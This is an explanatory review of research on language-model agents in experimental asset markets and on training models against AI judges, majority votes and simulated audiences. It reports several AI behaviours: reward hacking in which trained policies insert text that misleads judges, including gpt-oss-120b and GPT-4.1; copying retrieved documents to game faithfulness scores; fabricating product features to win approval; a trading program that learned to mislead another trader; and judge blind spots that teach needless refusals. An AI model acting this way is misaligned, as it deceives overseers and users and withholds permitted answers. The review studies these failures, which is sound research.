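*x*(now) = [(1 + *g*) × *x*(one period ago) − *g* × *x*(two periods ago)] / 1.05

Disturbances die out if *g* is below 1.05 and grow if it is above. *Evolution of market heuristics* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) models human forecasters as a changing mixture of four simple rules, including a weak trend rule with *g* = 0.4 and a strong one with *g* = 1.3. If everybody used the strong rule, the price would swing above and below 60, and the swings would grow by about 11% per period.

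The participants knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the value of 60. They did not know the price equation or one another's forecasts. Large bubbles formed in five of the six groups, and the price peaked at about 790 on average. The experimenters had capped forecasts at 1,000, but participants learned this only if they tried to enter a higher one. Hommes and colleagues attributed the bubbles to trend chasing. They also found that participants in the same group tended to settle on a common forecasting strategy, although they could not communicate.

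### Fifteen language models in the same market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 language models. They gave the models almost the same instructions as the human participants and first tested each model in markets with six copies of itself. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. They also tested whether each agent's forecasts were biased, meaning that they differed systematically from the actual prices. The next table shows some of the results, with their measures of overpricing converted into prices.

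| Population | Average price | Average peak | Runs with a bubble | Agents with biased forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 430 | 913 | 100% | 83% |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 425 | 954 | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 255 | 919 | 100% | 75% |
| People | 204 | 790 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 187 | 428 | 40% | 40% |
| o3 | 145 | 810 | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 95 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 66 | 0% | 81% |
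| GPT-5 Mini | 61 | 61 | 0% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60 | 60 | 0% | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles and seven did not, but at least 79% of the agents running each of those seven made biased forecasts. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60, and Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time.

Bubbles came mostly from models of moderate ability. Saxena and colleagues ranked the models by their results on mathematics and science tests, and showed them all the same gently rising price history to see how steeply each would extrapolate. The weaker models tended to extrapolate too cautiously to start a bubble, while the strongest usually worked out the fundamental value. The models in between could fit a curve to the recent prices and would extrapolate it upwards.

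An experiment with Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. The model formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to look for accelerating trends, bubbles appeared in 52% of 40 runs. In the replication of the Music Lab study, reasoning models generally herded less than other models, so the effect of reasoning seems to depend on what a model reasons about. A model will arrive at 60 if it reasons about dividends but may arrive at 900 if it reasons about the shape of the price curve.

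The training data of some of the strongest models probably included material about the experiment. When the researchers showed them the instructions, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 all identified the original paper. None guessed that the bubbles had reached nearly 1,000, and none reproduced the human prices exactly, so Saxena and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the main results. Memorization might still have helped copies of Gemini 3 Flash coordinate on 60.

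### How models that knew the value stopped forecasting it

The researchers then put six different models in one market. Markets made up only of Qwen3-14B or only of OLMO3-7B-Think had always formed bubbles, while those made up of any one of the other four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, never had. Of the 50 mixed runs, 26 produced a bubble. In six of these, the market was fairly calm for the first 25 periods before the large swings began. Another 15 runs had hardly any volatility. The models and instructions were the same in every run, so the outcomes differed only because of chance differences in the models' answers.

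Saxena and colleagues set up simpler markets to see how the stronger models were responding. Each market had five Qwen3-14B agents and either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini as the sixth. Both models started by forecasting the fundamental value of 60. The Qwen agents followed the trend and the price rose, and once it had passed 67, a forecast of 60 earned nothing. Both models responded to their failing forecasts by switching to following the trend.

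By the rules of the market, they were right to switch. Suppose the five other agents keep forecasting 500. The sixth agent's forecast *f* is exactly right if

*f* = ((5 × 500 + *f*) / 6 + 3) / 1.05

which gives *f* ≈ 475. An agent could know for certain that the stock is worth 60 and still have to forecast 475 to earn the full reward. Its goal is to be accurate about the price, and being accurate about the value helps only when the other agents also forecast the value. Keynes's investor is in the same position when he turns down an underpriced asset.

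GPT-5 Mini first combined the fundamental value with the trend and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to write about how the other participants were making their forecasts, and it predicted those forecasts before choosing its own. The table compares the results with those of a market of six Qwen3-14B agents. Earnings are in points per period, out of a possible 1,300.

| Sixth agent | Its earnings | Average earnings of the Qwen agents | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak |
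|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash earned more than the trend followers around it and made the bubbles sharper, especially on the way down. GPT-5 Mini slowed the rise in prices but earned less than the trend followers. The model that made prices more volatile therefore earned more. Neither model kept the price near 60, and a bubble formed in every run of both markets.

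The evidence for why Gemini 3 Flash did better is weaker than the evidence for the result. It comes from explanations the models wrote before each forecast, which may not describe how they arrived at their numbers. Gemini 3 Flash also sometimes mentioned the price equation, which the researchers had not given it, so part of its advantage may have come from prior knowledge that the Qwen agents lacked.

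### Programmed traders as an anchor

An earlier human experiment had participants whose forecasts did not depend on what paid best. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005), in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, used nearly the same market but added programmed traders that bought and sold as if the next price would always be 60. Anufriev and Hommes give the formula for these traders' share of the market:

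share = 1 − exp(−|last price − 60| / 200)

The share is zero when the price is 60 and grows as the price moves away. The experimenters added the programmed traders to prevent large bubbles.

If the last price was 100, the programmed traders make up 18% of the market. If all six people then forecast 100, the next price is 91.2, compared with 98.1 in the 2008 market. The difference is far greater at high prices. If the last price was 500, the programmed traders make up 89% of the market, and if all six people then forecast 1,000, the next price is about 159, compared with 955 in the 2008 market.

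In two of the seven groups that Anufriev and Hommes describe from the 2005 experiment, the price slowly approached 60. In two others it kept oscillating around 60 by a roughly constant amount, and in another two it swung widely at first and then began to settle. The last group was hard to classify, possibly because one participant had made a typing error. None of these patterns resembles the climb towards 1,000 that people produced in the 2008 experiment. The two experiments differed in other ways, such as the small random shocks to the 2005 price, but judging by the arithmetic, the programmed traders probably account for most of the difference in prices.

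This anchor limited how far the price could stray, but it did not make the price accurate. There were almost no programmed traders close to 60, so trend followers could keep the price in small, steady oscillations.

A forecaster who never moves from 60 would have a similar but weaker effect in the 2008 market. If the other five forecast the maximum of 1,000, the price is

((5 × 1,000 + 60) / 6 + 3) / 1.05 ≈ 806

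The price ceiling would be 955 with no fixed forecasters, and each one lowers it by about 149. Two would cap the price at about 657. Saxena and colleagues observed higher prices in their mixed market, so Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini cannot both have stayed at 60. Even if three forecasters, half of the market, were fixed, the price could still reach 508, more than eight times the fundamental value.

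Fixed forecasters help more before a bubble starts, because they weaken the feedback from forecasts to prices. If one of six forecasters is fixed, the other five can extrapolate with a factor *g* of up to 1.26 before price swings begin to grow. If two are fixed, the limit is about 1.58. One fixed forecaster would therefore not quite stabilise a market of people using the strong trend rule (*g* = 1.3), but two would.

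The programmed traders were effective because nobody paid them for forecasting the price. A forecaster paid like the others would earn nothing by continuing to predict 60 during a bubble, and the two language models that started at 60 soon changed their forecasts. To anchor the price, an agent therefore has to know the value and have a reward or programming that keeps it acting on that value when the price differs.

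### Markets in which the agents trade

Other researchers have let language models buy and sell shares instead of only forecasting. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each of 20 copies of a model 100 units of cash and four shares. Every period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 units with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters redeemed each share for 14 units.

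The fundamental value was 14 throughout. A share held through the last period returned an average of 14.7, made up of the 14 redemption and an average dividend of 0.7. With interest, 14 units of cash would grow to the same amount. Nobody should therefore have paid more than 14 in the last period or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. Unlike in the forecasting market, agents' earnings in this market depended partly on the value itself, through the dividends and the redemption.

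Most of the models kept the price fairly close to 14. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. It was about 4 for Grok-2, whose markets formed a modest bubble and then crashed, and about 5 for GPT-3.5. It was about 21 for the average price across 19 human markets with the same rules. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models trade much more rationally than people, though one of their three markets with mixed models formed a noticeable bubble.

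In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used almost the same design with 14 models and 20 periods, and reported that the agents produced price bubbles like those of human traders. The agents' typical errors ranged from about 0.03 for DeepSeek V3 to more than 10 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The average price across all models rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back.

The papers disagree partly because they define "bubble" differently. Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* counts any price above the fundamental value of 14, whereas *Machine Spirits*, by Saxena and colleagues, requires a price at least five times the fundamental value, which would be 70 in Ouyang and Sui's market. Three periods above 70 would give a 20-period run a typical error of at least 21, twice the average for the worst models. Most of the bubbles in *Dissecting AI Trading* would therefore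 not count as bubbles in *Machine Spirits*. Even the worst markets in *Dissecting AI Trading* were closer to the fundamental value than the average human price in Henning and colleagues' experiment.

The same models did worse in Ouyang and Sui's markets, and the definition cannot explain why. GPT-4o's typical error was 5.3, compared with 0.9 in Henning and colleagues' markets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 4.3, compared with 0.7. Ouyang and Sui told their agents that the fundamental value was exactly 14 at all times, but their prompt showed prices from only the last three periods, which may have drawn attention to the recent trend. Henning and colleagues warned their agents twice in the prompt that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might bring in only 14. Neither team tested whether these details mattered.

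Ouyang and Sui showed that the wording of a prompt can have a large effect on prices. The average price was about 17 with their standard prompt, 22.3 when they told every agent to chase price trends, and 15.4 when they told agents to rely on fundamentals. Two teams whose instructions differed in this way could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The comparison with the forecasting market involves larger differences in design. The forecasting market never redeems the stock, so there is no date by which the price must return to 60. Its agents also have to calculate the value themselves, and they cannot run out of money. These differences make bubbles easier to start and sustain. Trading in itself probably doesn't keep prices close to the value. In *Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz compared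 human markets where people only forecast, only traded or did both, and found larger errors when people traded.

A promised redemption does not guarantee accurate prices either, because an agent may plan to sell before the end. When assets were overpriced in Ouyang and Sui's markets, agents were more likely to write that they were buying to resell at a higher price. Accurate models also became less accurate when they traded with other models. Llama 3.3 70B had a typical error of 0.2 in markets where it was the only model, but 2.9 in mixed markets. Some markets that mixed two models were about as overpriced as markets with only the more bubble-prone model.

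Language models can do worse than people in simpler markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested them in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post bids and offers for a good and economic theory predicts a single price. Prices converged on that prediction less well than in human markets. The close pricing in Henning and colleagues' experiment may therefore reflect how easy it was to work out the number 14 rather than general trading skill.

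### When the agents stop trusting the anchor

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which every agent could see the stock's fundamental value in every round. The value started at 100, rose to 120 and then fell to 90. Language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the value when language models made up more of the market, because they bought when the stock was priced below its value and sold when it was priced above it. Their similarity helped here, since they all pushed the price toward the value.

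The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt. All eight falsely stated that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. With this commentary, the language models made prices less accurate. When they were the only traders, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. With neutral commentary, every order had moved the price towards the true value, but with the false commentary only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did.

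This was a severe test, because every agent received the same commentary, which included instructions on what to do. In a real market, some people would usually have read something else. Even so, the result shows that the information agents receive anchors them to reality less firmly than the rules of the market do, since false commentary could not have influenced the programmed traders of 2005.

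Ross and colleagues also had seven models trade in 64 scenarios and compared the part of their behaviour that the gap between price and value did not explain. More capable models were more alike in this part, so their errors would cancel out less in a large market. The comparison covers 21 pairs, but these pairs share models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations.

### From 50 periods to a real market

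The forecasting market demonstrates a mechanism, but it cannot show how often the mechanism operates in real markets or how large its effects are. Each of the six agents supplied a sixth of the average forecast, so one model's change of strategy moved the price noticeably. The strength of the anchor also depends on the interest rate, which was 5% per period. If a period were one trading day and the rate were 5% a year, the same equation would close only about 0.02% of the gap each day. Real prices do not follow this equation, so neither figure applies to a stock exchange.

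The fundamental value was also constant, and anyone could calculate it with one division. In a real market, investors disagree about future income, and even afterwards it is hard to tell a bubble from a reasonable forecast that proved wrong. This uncertainty could make bubbles more likely, because agents have less reason to trust their own estimates. But real markets also have investors who research companies, bet against overpriced shares and lose money when they are wrong. None of the markets with AI agents described here included human traders.

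Feedback can also work in the opposite direction. If farmers expect a high price for wheat, they plant more of it and the price falls, which makes their forecast wrong. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both in this kind of market and in the kind where forecasts are self-fulfilling and, according to Saxena and colleagues, found that the models could distinguish between the two. Results from self-fulfilling markets do not carry over to the other kind.

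Fifty periods are too few to show what would happen if unsuccessful agents lost their money or developers retrained them. Selection could remove the trend followers, or it could favour models like Gemini 3 Flash that profit from them. Many commercial trading systems also learn by reinforcement instead of following a prompt, and they might find strategies that these models did not. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a trading program that controlled posts on a simulated social network, learned to mislead another trader and raised its own profit by about 50%. It also describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people, and a separate study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. It is still unknown which of these behaviours dominates in live markets.

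## Training experiments with an AI judge as the reward

In the forecasting market, Gemini 3 Flash earned the most by predicting what the other forecasters would do. A policy that learns from an AI judge optimizes against only one other system, so researchers can track what happens more closely than in a market if they can measure quality independently of the judge.

### Measuring over-optimization with a gold judge

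Having people rate the responses at many points in each training run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold judge in place of human raters. This judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized a policy against one of the smaller judges and recorded the scores from both that judge and the gold judge.

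They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* responses and leaves the policy's weights alone. Either way, the smaller judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

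Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, so it measures how far the policy has moved. The coefficient α sets the early gains and β sets how fast they turn into losses. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

The best-of-*n* formula peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which reaches 4 at about 147 samples.

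| Samples per question | Distance *d* | Gold score of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. The gold score later declines slowly and would not return to 0 until about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

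For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so the peak is very sensitive to β. In the experiments, larger judges had a smaller β and almost the same α. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is about 20. If a better judge lowers β to 0.15, the peak rises to 1.55 and moves to a KL divergence of about 106. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore allow much longer training before the gold score starts to fall.

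The models of selection showed that independent and normally distributed errors could not produce the fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy starts to write responses unlike any in the judge's training data, such as far longer answers.

In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not change the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Policy size also mattered less than they expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

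Training new judges on fresh labels should help more. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with a new judge trained on new labels for each round. If the coefficients stay the same in every round, this adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. In the example with β = 0.2, four rounds would raise the score from 0.90 to 2.14. They did not test the calculation, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

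Later work extended the curve to other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall in the gold score and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that this research mostly takes the judge as given, so developers can't use it to work out how far they can train with a particular set of preference labels.

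All of these policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable policies might one day do so, and that the researchers' formulas could then fail.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design with much stronger models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

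Some of the judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and then were trained with a reward of 1 − (error)²/81, so a score three points off still earned 0.89. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. A full run took about 120 hours, and a reasoning judge needed as many processors as the policy it was scoring.

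The judges that did not reason reproduced the 2022 curve. Most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their gold scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the gold scores alone, over-optimization would appear to be solved.

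The researchers then inspected more than 100 responses from the policy trained from Llama. The policy had stopped doing what users asked, and every one of these responses instead contained text that misled the judge into treating a useless answer as the correct one. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to include rules against this behaviour, but the gold judge still gave the responses high scores.

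The same responses also misled a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the hard prompts, again by misleading the judge. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the starting model seems to affect whether a policy finds such a strategy.

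### Why agreement on a test did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 ordinary responses. Their measure is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
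| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

A developer who chose a judge by this test would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, whose policies ended with low gold scores. The two judges that scored about 86 had opposite outcomes. The test used responses from the same collection as the judges' training data, but a policy in training moves towards responses outside that collection. Agreement on ordinary responses is therefore little guide to how a judge will score the responses that matter most late in training.

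Judges that reasoned for about 43 tokens (words or pieces of words) before scoring led to worse reward hacking than those that reasoned for about 200. Judges that reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens led to the highest average gold scores of the three.

The high gold scores seem to have depended on small judges that imitated the larger gold judge's reasoning. These judges probably also picked up its weaknesses, so text that misled them misled the gold judge as well. The result with GPT-4.1 suggests that these weaknesses extend beyond one family of models. A falling gold score is still good evidence that training has gone wrong, but a rise is much weaker evidence of success. This is because the gold judge is itself a proxy, and a policy can learn to exploit it without ever receiving its scores.

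*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes another judge that did well on static tests, scoring 88.3 on one benchmark for judges and 90.8 on another, slightly ahead of a much larger reference model. In the paper's multilingual training, models got better at following instructions about texts in Indian languages but, in the same runs and the same language, lost the ability to extract information from them. An average over both skills could have hidden the loss.

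A policy can mislead a judge without having the judge's approval as a goal, since training strengthens whatever scored well. To test for such a goal, Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach a model what its grader prefers and what another authority, such as users or the law, prefers. They did this at several stages of training to see whose preferences the model came to follow. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The rewards there came from checkable answers, so training against an AI judge could still have a different result.

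### What a judge's mistakes teach

The policies that misled gpt-oss-120b exploited a general weakness in it. Judges also make narrower mistakes, such as rejecting correct answers on a particular subject. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied how such mistakes affect a policy that can either answer a factual question or reply "I don't know".

Isolated mistakes by the judge did little damage, because the policy memorized the wrong answer only for that one question. When the mistakes followed a pattern, they also affected new questions. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, and the policy trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind.

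The policy could still name 94% of the capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the reply "I don't know". When they changed only those 12 verdicts by hand and nothing else in the training, refusals rose from 5% to 90%. Neither the policy's overall accuracy nor its overall refusal rate revealed the problem, because the category was such a small part of the test.

A judge's knowledge did not pass to the policy in the same way. Policies trained with the answer key or a far stronger judge were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if they disagreed. The grader's knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions. A knowledgeable judge may therefore not make up for a policy's lack of knowledge, at least on questions of fact.

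### Copied text that scores as faithful

Gold judges cannot determine whether answers are true, but for some tasks researchers can withhold an answer key from training and check answers against it afterwards. Nagori (2026) did this in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a model writes an answer based on them. Developers often score these answers with AI judges that have no answer key. One common criterion is faithfulness, which is whether the documents support the answer.

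The policies in this study learned to copy from documents. An answer copied word for word is perfectly faithful to its source, so a judge without an answer key would rate it as highly faithful even if it didn't address the question. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the policies gave the right answer 21% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the base model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

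The accuracy figures count only answers that a policy stated itself, so a policy that pasted in a passage and never answered got no credit. That standard is fair for a user who wants an answer, but it means at least part of the drop in accuracy comes from missing answers rather than false ones. When a policy answered first and then copied a passage, the answer was still there and the copied text only added clutter. Another trick, repeating the question inside marked tags, did not reduce accuracy.

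Penalizing bad formatting, a common defence, made the copying worse. In Nagori's comparison, repeated with six random seeds, the copy rate was 0.27 when the training pipeline only cleaned up the outputs and 0.99 when it used the penalty. Copying also left more answers unscored. RAGAS Faithfulness, which relies on an AI judge, returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. Its averages therefore left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

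Nagori trained the policies on easily computed stand-ins for the judges' scores instead of the scores themselves. These stand-ins were based on word matching, such as how much an answer overlaps with the retrieved text, and copying is an easy way to increase overlap. The judges might have been harder to exploit, so we cannot infer from the drop in accuracy how much damage direct training on a faithfulness judge would do.

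*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, because the reward in its experiments was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported by the documents. Policies learned to copy there too, and the usual defences led to other shortcuts. A penalty for moving away from the base model kept copying at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as many questions and its answers became shorter and emptier. With a penalty for copying, the policy declined most questions. Every standard version raised the reward, but two AI judges that compared whole answers preferred none of them to the base model. A reward that gave credit only for sentences the policy wrote itself did better, though the judges rated its answers about equal to the base model's.

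The opposite mistake is possible when the reward comes from an answer key. According to *MedAgent-R1* (2026), medical agents rewarded only for correct final answers would search for evidence, then ignore it and guess from what they had memorized. The paper's remedy rewards a correct answer only if it is also faithful to the evidence.

### Training for a simulated audience's approval

The judges described so far had instructions to assess quality, but a company or a campaign may care only about which message people prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to produce messages that people prefer and measured the effect on the models' honesty.

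One study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 invented people, each of whom read both messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's written reactions.

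The audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions, biographies or articles they were based on. An invented feature could therefore make a pitch more attractive, and the audience had no way to check it. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case made of soft silicone, although the description did not mention silicone. The prompt included an instruction to be truthful, but nothing in the reward enforced it.

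El and Zou measured dishonesty by giving GPT-4o each message with its source and asking whether the message misrepresented the source. The next table compares the models before and after training with text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of comparisons with its earlier version.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
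|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models also wrote slightly more populist campaign statements, and more posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. But Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more comparisons, so winning did not always require deception.

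Some of the paper's headline figures combine results from different training runs, which makes the trade-off look neater than it is. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the run with the 6.3% gain had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, do come from a single run.

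The percentages are also relative increases in small numbers. The 14.0% rise in misleading sales pitches is about three more pitches out of 1,024, and the 188.6% rise is an increase from about 17 posts to 49. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times and averaged the results, which shows how consistent the check is but not how much a second training run would differ. They also labelled 100 messages by hand, 20 for each type of harm, and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Twenty messages are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of a few percent, and most of the rates in the table are only a few percent.

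The choice of audience mattered a great deal. El and Zou repeated the training with invented people described by age, sex, education and income instead of by a biography. The models won by similar or larger margins. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. On social media, disinformation fell in three of the four runs. The effects on populism and sales look fairly robust, while those on disinformation may depend on what a particular audience likes.

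In the sales task, real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. Human participants compared pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and chose the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated audience. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, so this again measures approval rather than accuracy. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might weaken the effect. They also point out that if AI assistants start to buy things on people's behalf, simulated customers will accurately model real ones.

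### Where AI feedback has improved quality

Researchers designed many of these experiments to find failures and often trained well past the point where an ordinary project would stop, so the results overstate how often AI feedback goes wrong in practice. In the curves of Gao and colleagues, the gold score rises before it falls, and a developer who stops near the peak keeps the gain. But finding the peak requires a measurement other than the judge's score.

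Liu and colleagues mention two earlier successes with reasoning judges. In 2024, Guan and colleagues used them to train models to follow safety rules. In 2025, Ma and colleagues trained models on general reasoning questions whose answers are hard to check by rule, and found that a reasoning judge gave better results than a rule-based checker. Ma's judge only had to decide whether an answer was correct, which is a much narrower task than deciding whether an essay is good.

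AI feedback has also improved search. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that included a rubric based on expert knowledge. The model had learned very little from an all-or-nothing reward, because only about 6.5% of the groups of attempts contained differences it could learn from. Of the rewards tested, only the one with the rubric improved retrieval both in the first few results and further down the list.

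The researchers tested whether the gains came only from gaming their own judge, and the gains held up on three measures that did not depend on it. As part of this check, two judges from different model families scored the final answers against a correct answer, without seeing the rubric. The design probably also helped, because the trained model wrote only the queries and a separate, fixed model wrote the answers. The trained model therefore had little opportunity to put persuasive text in front of those two judges.

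*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) based the reward on whether separate facts in a long answer held up when the system checked them across several sources. This training raised factual recall and faithfulness on two benchmarks. A policy gains less from short or empty answers when it is rewarded for including the relevant facts than when it is rewarded for general faithfulness. However, evaluations of long answers usually rely on language models to check each claim, so the improvement is less certain than if people had verified it.

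Giving the judge a rubric does not always prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that judges with a rubric rated some trained policies above the original model, while judges without one preferred the original. These policies improved mainly at completeness and at including what the rubric listed, while their factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. A stronger judge reduced the hacking but did not stop it where the rubric left out an important kind of failure.

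The clearest evidence of success comes from cases where the judge compared specific claims or answers with something the policy didn't control, such as a reference answer or a set of documents. There is much less evidence of lasting gains when the judge scores free-form writing on overall impression, as GPT-4.1 did when the Llama policies misled it. Training length also makes these results harder to generalize. In the runs with reasoning judges, gold scores began to rise rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. A team that stopped at step 500 would have seen slow, steady improvement and might reasonably have decided to train for longer.

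## Training experiments with a model's own majority vote as the reward

A developer without an answer key or a trusted judge can use the majority-vote reward, which a model receives for giving its own most common answer. Training on this signal has worked as well as training on true answers in some experiments and has ruined the model in others.

### The training loop

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward in a simple loop in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The researchers took a majority vote over the readable final answers to each problem and used the resulting rewards to update the weights. The updated model then wrote the solutions for the next step's votes.

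Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem give the answer 8. The average reward is 20/32 = 0.625, so the rewards for those 20 solutions are 0.375 above average and the rewards for the other 12 are 0.625 below it. The update therefore makes the answer 8 more likely. If all 32 solutions agree, every reward equals the average, and the problem has no further effect on the model.

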